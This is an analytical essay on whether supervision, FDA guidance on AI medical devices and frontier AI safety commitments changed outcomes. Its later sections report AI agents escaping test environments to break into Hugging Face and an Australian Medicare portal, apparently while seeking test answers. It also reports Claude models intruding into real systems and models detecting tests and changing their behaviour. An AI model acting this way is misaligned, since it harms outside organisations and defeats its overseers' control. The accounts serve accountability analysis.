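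*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines a sudden drop in supervision. In 1983 a regulator of savings and loan associations moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the supervisory staff didn't go, so examinations fell sharply for a time. The institutions in that region took more risks than those elsewhere, and more of them failed.

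Neither study isolates model validation. Examiners also look at loans, capital and managers, and any of these could account for the benefit. The closest evidence on models is less encouraging. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examined German banks after new capital rules let them use their own credit models, subject to the supervisor's approval. The models gave loans a lower chance of default than the banks' other loans had, but these loans defaulted more often. Banks had an incentive to make optimistic estimates because lower estimates let them hold less capital, and the approval process did not remove that incentive.

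Research on the 2011 guidance lacks a comparison group. The OCC and the Federal Reserve applied it at the same time to all the large banks they supervised, so there were no similar American banks without it. The FDIC's adoption in 2017 offers a better comparison, because a researcher could compare banks just above and just below its $1 billion threshold. But the FDIC had already used the guidance at its larger banks, which makes the start date unclear, and banks near the threshold may have too few important models for any effect to show up in their losses.

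The other obstacle is secrecy. MRAs, supervisory ratings and validation reports are confidential, and banks don't publish how much of a loss came from a bad model. Outsiders therefore learn about model failures mainly when a bank loses billions or collapses. Banks don't announce the bad loan models that validators stopped in time, so the public cases may make validation look less effective than it is.

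Even with the data, a simple count of findings would mislead, because examiners write more of them at worse banks. Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many open findings as its peers and then failed, but the findings didn't cause the failure. To learn whether findings reduce losses, researchers would have to compare banks that received a finding with banks that had equally serious weaknesses but didn't receive one. Only the agencies have the records to do that.

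## What the guidance changed in medical AI devices

The FDA publishes more about each medical device than bank regulators publish about any bank's models. For most devices it authorises, anyone can read a short summary of the evidence and look up recalls and reports of malfunctions or injuries. *AEGIS*, a paper proposing a monitoring system for medical AI, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026.

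If guidance made these devices safer, it must have led makers to test them better, and the better testing must have prevented failures. Researchers have used the public summaries to study the first step and recalls to study the second. But the FDA's advice reached all makers at once, so neither kind of study has a comparison group of similar devices that the advice didn't cover.

### Public summaries before and after 2021

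In 2025 researchers scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices that the FDA had reviewed by December 2024. They looked for 17 kinds of information about how the maker had developed the model and how well it worked. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no performance figures, such as sensitivity.

Scores were 0.88 points higher after the Good Machine Learning Practice principles came out in 2021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The rise is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to less than one extra item per device.

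Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, made a similar comparison item by item for 691 devices authorised between 1995 and July 2023:

| What the public record included | Authorised before 2021 | Authorised in 2021 or later |
|---|---|---|
| A test for bias between groups of patients | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Test or validation data available online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
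| A measure of efficacy | 23.8% | 35.8% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| A related peer-reviewed paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |

The increase in bias testing would be expected from the principles, which recommend data that represent the intended patients, but the fall in reported safety assessments would not. Over the whole period, only 4.5 percent of the summaries described the demographics of the patients studied. The before-and-after comparison is also imprecise, because the later group starts in January 2021 and the principles were not published until that October.

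Both comparisons could partly reflect a change in the kinds of device on the market. Suppose makers of image-enhancing software always report 2 of the 17 items and makers of diagnostic software always report 4. If diagnostic software grows from 30 to 70 percent of new devices, the average rises from 2.6 to 3.4 even though no maker has changed what it reports. That 0.8-point rise would account for nearly all of the 0.88-point gain.

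*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) covers only summaries from 2021 to 2025, when makers had time to get used to the principles. Salih, Díaz and colleagues searched these summaries for evidence on six qualities, including fairness, robustness and usability. The share with evidence on fairness, such as separate results for men and women, rose from 12.8 to 33.5 percent. The share with evidence on usability, such as tests with clinicians, fell from 36.2 to 16.2 percent. Summaries from later years were no more likely to cover at least three of the six qualities.

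These percentages overstate how much evidence the makers provided. Salih and colleagues started with 1,105 summaries and set aside 586 that contained nothing relevant. They found no real evidence in 128 of the remaining 519, so about 65 percent of all the summaries had none on any of the six qualities.

Under the 2021 principles, device makers should consider both patient groups and the people who use the device. A company that has recorded its patients' age and sex can cheaply break down existing test results by those traits, while a usability study needs doctors and time. Makers may therefore have favored the analysis by patient group because it was cheaper, or reviewers may have asked for it more often. The summaries don't contain enough information to tell these explanations apart.

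### What the summaries leave out

A public summary contains only a small part of what a maker sends the FDA. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues examined the 168 AI devices they counted as authorised in 2024 in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). Only 29.2 percent of the summaries reported both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the device correctly clears), and 15.5 percent reported patients' race or ethnicity.

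Only 91 of the 168 summaries mentioned cybersecurity, although the 2022 cybersecurity law was already in force. Some of the other 77 devices may fall outside that law, but many of their makers probably sent the FDA security documents that the summaries don't mention. Makers could also have sent subgroup results that the summaries leave out.

The same problem affects the improvements. A company can raise its score by mentioning a test it has always run, so a better summary doesn't prove that its testing improved.

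In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched beyond the summaries and could link 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025 to a registered clinical trial. Three of those devices had trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any that a maker hadn't listed there. They also caution that missing public evidence doesn't necessarily mean weak oversight.

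The number is alarming as a measure of whether these devices help patients, but it is a poor measure of whether makers followed the guidance, because the FDA doesn't ask most of them for this kind of trial. For software that helps doctors read images, the FDA instead recommends a reader study in its draft guidance.

### Change control plans in use

Almarie and colleagues also found predetermined change control plans for 28 of the 168 devices, or 16.7 percent. The final guidance on such plans for AI devices appeared only in December 2024, so the makers must have written nearly all of them without it. They could draw on the statute, the 2023 draft and their discussions with reviewers.

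The plans are optional, and a company that doesn't expect to retrain its model doesn't need one, so a low count doesn't mean that makers ignored the FDA. It is unclear how much uptake has grown since 2024.

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that its developers updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. The developers could not test it on patients whose data they had used in training, and they had to check that it was not meaningfully worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

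The plan's two parts have the names that the FDA proposed in its 2019 discussion paper and later dropped, which is unusually direct evidence that a non-binding document shaped what a developer did. This evidence doesn't show that the update was safer as a result, since the FDA might have required the same tests in a new submission.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of failures, found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, or 6.3 percent, by November 2024. A recall can mean correcting a device or removing it, and one device can be recalled several times. Counting each device in each recall separately, there were 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year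 of authorisation, roughly twice the share for all devices that go through the 510(k) route.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. If 4 percent of validated devices were recalled, for example, about 10 percent of the others would be. The researchers adjusted for the year of authorisation, the medical specialty and whether the maker was publicly traded.

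They didn't allow for whether the device was pure software or included hardware, though recall rates differed between the two. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with hardware, against 2.1 percent of those that were only software.

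In the raw data, devices without a clinical study were also recalled more often, at 7.8 percent against 2.6 percent of those with one. The gap shrank after Ren and colleagues allowed for hardware and many other features. They estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9 percent chance of being recalled within a year if it had no clinical study, and 3.7 percent if it had one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Their method is designed to pull weak effects towards zero, so it may understate the difference, but the link between missing clinical studies and recalls is less secure than the 2025 result suggests.

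Hardware problems alone could produce such a link. A company might get a new scanner authorised with laboratory tests alone, then recall it for a mechanical fault that no study of its AI would have caught. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a low battery and for lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. They also list recalls more relevant to AI, such as one for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problems reported for recalled devices involved how people used them, which a clinical study might reveal but a test on stored images would not.

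Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Larger companies may also have more devices in use and more staff looking for faults. Guidance that improved monitoring could therefore increase recalls while making patients safer.

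The two recall studies examine whether devices with the kind of evidence the FDA recommends fail less often. Such devices probably do, though by an uncertain amount. Neither study tests whether the guidance changed anything.

### Reported harms

Reports of individual accidents are even harder to use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's adverse event database from 2010 to 2023. Nearly two-thirds concerned two products, a system that identifies bacteria and a home blood glucose monitor. These counts don't show that the two products are dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device, and their makers may report problems more conscientiously than others do.

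The reports also leave out basic facts. None gave the location of the event, and 73 percent didn't indicate whether a health professional had made the report. Two of the 943 reports were classified as deaths, but the text of both indicated that the device wasn't to blame.

Some of the failures most typical of AI don't count as reportable events. Suppose a program tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80 percent chance of a disease, and only 30 have it. The program is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because an 80 percent estimate allows for some healthy patients. Someone has to compare the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group. Detecting a slow decline in a model's accuracy requires the same kind of comparison.

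Hospitals could make that comparison. In November 2026 ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, announced that it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide in advance how they would detect a failure and who could take a device offline.

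### Safer devices or more uniform submissions?

Those who think the guidance improved safety can argue that its main successes are invisible. The brain-bleed software in the earlier example worked much better on one manufacturer's scanners than on another's. If a reviewer asked for results by scanner, the company might retrain the model or limit its use to the first kind of scanner. The public summary would describe only the improved product. A company that had read the FDA's advice might fix the problem before applying, and then even the reviewer wouldn't know.

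That argument is plausible, but review would have achieved some of the same results without the guidance, since reviewers were apparently asking for much of this material before the January 2025 draft.

Sceptics can answer that the guidance mostly taught companies what to put in a submission. The FDA's advice sets no general minimum for accuracy, so a maker can add a table of results for each patient group without changing the model, much as New York employers can keep using software with a poor bias audit. The public record fits this view, since makers report more subgroup results but cover no more of the six qualities overall. This would be symbolic compliance if the new tables satisfied reviewers without leading anyone to improve a device.

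The public evidence can't decide between them. If confidential review fixed many faults, the summaries could look exactly as they do now.

### What the FDA could publish

The FDA has much of the missing evidence in its own files. It could release the following without naming companies:

- what makers did after each major request about AI, such as retraining the model, narrowing its use, running a new study or only adding an explanation;
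- the first and last test results for each device, including results for patient groups and types of equipment;
- how complete the full submissions were each year, scored in the same way as the public summaries;
- how many applications makers withdrew after a request they couldn't satisfy.

Suppose reviewers asked for subgroup results 100 times. If 25 of those requests led to a better model or a narrower use, the review was catching real problems. If 98 led only to another table, the review was mostly producing paperwork, though some of those tables would have given reviewers good reason to drop their concerns.

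Researchers could separate the effect of guidance from that of review by comparing first submissions from before and after the January 2025 draft. If the gaps in accuracy between patient groups shrank, companies were probably improving their models before a reviewer asked. If the gaps stayed the same size but companies reported them more often, the draft had changed only what companies reported.

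Change control plans need a separate count, because makers don't have to send each change to the FDA. The agency could ask makers how many retrained versions they tested under their plans and how many failed. Each version that a maker held back for missing a limit in its plan would be a case of the plan keeping a weaker product from patients.

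## What the commitments changed at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies own the evidence about their models and decide how much of it to publish, whereas the FDA holds most of the missing evidence about medical devices. A safety commitment could lead a company to disclose more, test more, or make a different decision about training or releasing a model. Disclosure and outside testing have clearly grown since 2023, but decisions that a company would not have made without its commitments are much harder to find.

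### Sixteen companies and their White House promises

The main measurement covers the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored all 16 companies that signed. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, giving a 1 if the evidence was good enough and a 0 if it wasn't. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

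The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (76.7 percent) and Microsoft (73.3 percent). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3 percent.

Companies scored highest on the commitment to help people recognise AI-generated content, averaging 92.2 percent. That average is inflated because half of the companies didn't make the audio or image models the commitment covers and mostly got the points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

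The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that doesn't match its company scores.) Their second-lowest average, 34.4 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who find vulnerabilities. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

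Companies scored zero for work they did not disclose, although only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Suppose two companies protect their model weights equally well, in all three ways the indicators cover. If only one describes its precautions on its website, it scores 100 percent and the other scores zero, even though the other may have stayed silent to avoid helping thieves. The low average score for security is therefore partly a result of companies not disclosing what they do.

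The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse there.

A bigger problem for judging the commitments is that nobody scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the early signatories' business practices fitted the promises better. A company that already attacked its own models to find weaknesses could promise to do so and score well without changing anything.

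In the two years since the scoring, most of the largest developers have published safety frameworks, and several have let outsiders examine risks inside the company. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the scoring.

### Publishing a framework after Seoul

The companies' promise at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework is easier to check. According to METR's list, 14 of the 20 signatories had published something, counting partial efforts by IBM and Samsung.

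Most of the frameworks were incomplete. The 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the median one about 18 percent of the available marks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades what companies do as well as what they write. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

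The summit deadline therefore had an effect on disclosure, but a framework's existence is poor evidence of how its company behaves.

### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since 1 January 2026. The number of incident reports the state has received is unclear, and the state's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. Most of the public evidence comes from complaints by outsiders and from one attack that the law didn't cover.

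The first complaint came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. For models with that rating, its framework calls for safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities.

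OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified the rule in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber risk could also work on its own for long periods. Even if OpenAI had always meant this, it settled the meaning of its own rule in a document released with the product, which a medical device maker could not do with a change control plan.

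In September the Midas Project complained again. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models. This complaint should be easier to judge because it depends on whether the assessments are public. It is unclear whether the state has acted on either complaint.

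In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when hundreds of AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the agents, according to a letter to OpenAI from several state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

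None of this triggered SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is probably because the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, then asked California to strengthen the law. One expert suggested to Fortune that a tougher law might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

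*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Its contributors, two of whom have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, call the law a "critical first step" but want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The first year went badly in that respect, because the best-known incident of 2026 triggered no duty to report.

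### The state sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't need SB 53 to act. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

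The first page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were using other people's computers. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

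If the state wins, general consumer protection law will have done more than the statute on safety frameworks to enforce a company's statements about testing. It is unclear whether the attorney general has penalised anyone under SB 53.

Newsom has also responded to the law's gaps with a September executive order that asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors inside the companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 18 November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

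### What companies disclosed about their own agents

OpenAI published more cases after the Hugging Face attack. By 16 October, it had described 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to an October 2026 Fortune article on four of the disclosures. In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

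Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests from its own records for similar cases. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

In August, while collecting records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic's staff discovered that the company's first search had missed some transcripts. They then found a fourth incident, from January, that the search had also missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

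The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, with the usual safeguards switched off. It found that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, as Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

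Counting such cases is a bad way to compare companies, because one that searches 481 million transcripts will find incidents that a less thorough company would miss, and the less thorough company would look safer. The dates are more informative. Australia waited about three months to hear about its portal, and Anthropic took seven months to discover its January incident. Both companies eventually disclosed a good deal, but neither had monitoring that reliably caught the problem when it happened.

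Companies also control how they explain what went wrong. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from that statement. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

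The voluntary commitments explain only part of this openness. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it secret. Anthropic and Meta reported their own cases within days of OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment also played a part.

### METR's test of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic promised regular risk reports in its 2026 policy. METR's reviews of those reports are a better test of their substance than the number of documents published. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models from February to July. It is 186 pages long, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

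In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

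METR described this review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. Anthropic deserves credit for removing nothing, since the conclusions were unflattering.

Earlier reviews were similar. In March METR criticised some of the reasoning in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but wrote that Anthropic's report did not "adequately" support that conclusion. METR usually agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but was much less impressed by the arguments for them, so a reader who looked only at the ratings would overestimate how far outside reviewers had confirmed the company's work.

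The argument from limited abilities also gets weaker with each new model. In June, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR still thought, partly because of extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR thought that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it still considered the risk of catastrophe low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

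For the November work, Anthropic gave METR much better access to its records, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That is a reasonable motive for a company worried about a race, but the redactions leave outsiders to trust METR's summary instead of Anthropic's.

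### More testing, with weaker conclusions

Outside testing has increased since Wang and colleagues collected their evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. The 2023 commitments included external testing, and later frameworks repeated that promise, so the commitments probably helped to make it normal. But the companies also needed to understand models that were becoming more capable and harder to control, and they might have invited testers anyway.

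The tests may also be less informative than they used to be. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so even full access to a company's records may not reveal how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. The problem with tests is well documented, and Anthropic lists the same possibility among the limitations of its August risk report. Rost also compares six ways of governing AI, rating the FDA's accountability as strong and the companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six. These ratings are one person's judgement.

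### Did a company train or release anything differently?

A convincing case would be a company following a rule it had written in advance, despite some disadvantage to itself. The closest example is Anthropic's May 2025 release of a model with filters against biological weapons. Its policy led it to include the filters because it could no longer rule out that the model was over a danger threshold. Without the rule, it might well have waited for proof that the model was dangerous.

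Amodei has since given other reasons for the filters. In a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, he wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. The company would probably have built some filters without a written policy. The policy made it act earlier and changed how it released the model, but not whether it did. The safeguard also did not always work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that spot dangerous requests, had a gap it had failed to notice for eleven months.

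Amodei also counts the delayed release of Mythos among decisions that cost Anthropic a lot of money. Safety commitments are supposed to produce such delays, but Anthropic had already replaced its promise to pause with a promise to delay in two narrow situations, and in his list Amodei does not attribute the Mythos delay to either. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced its decisions in several cases, including some that the public could not see. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, but weaker evidence that a published rule made it do so.

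It is also unclear why Anthropic held back the model it calls Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* both discuss. Companies keep models private for many reasons, such as the cost of running them or a wish to use them first for their own research.

Companies have also weakened commitments when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Calvin also complained that the company's separate framework for complying with the law has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended both the framework and the weaker safety policy as necessary for flexibility. He thinks Anthropic's main influence comes from showing competitors that a leading company can behave responsibly.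 This could be true even if no rule ever stopped an Anthropic release, but that influence would be very hard to measure.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida requested a court order, a larger decision with even more possible causes. OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules because of the Hugging Face attack, so in this case the attack's effect on the commitments was at least as large as their effect on the company.

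One of OpenAI's promises had stronger backing than its safety framework. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from the company before they let it restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring. OpenAI's directors must now consider only its mission when making decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. OpenAI accepted this duty because it needed official permission, much as a device maker accepts a reviewer's terms. It is unclear whether the duty affected the decision to pause.
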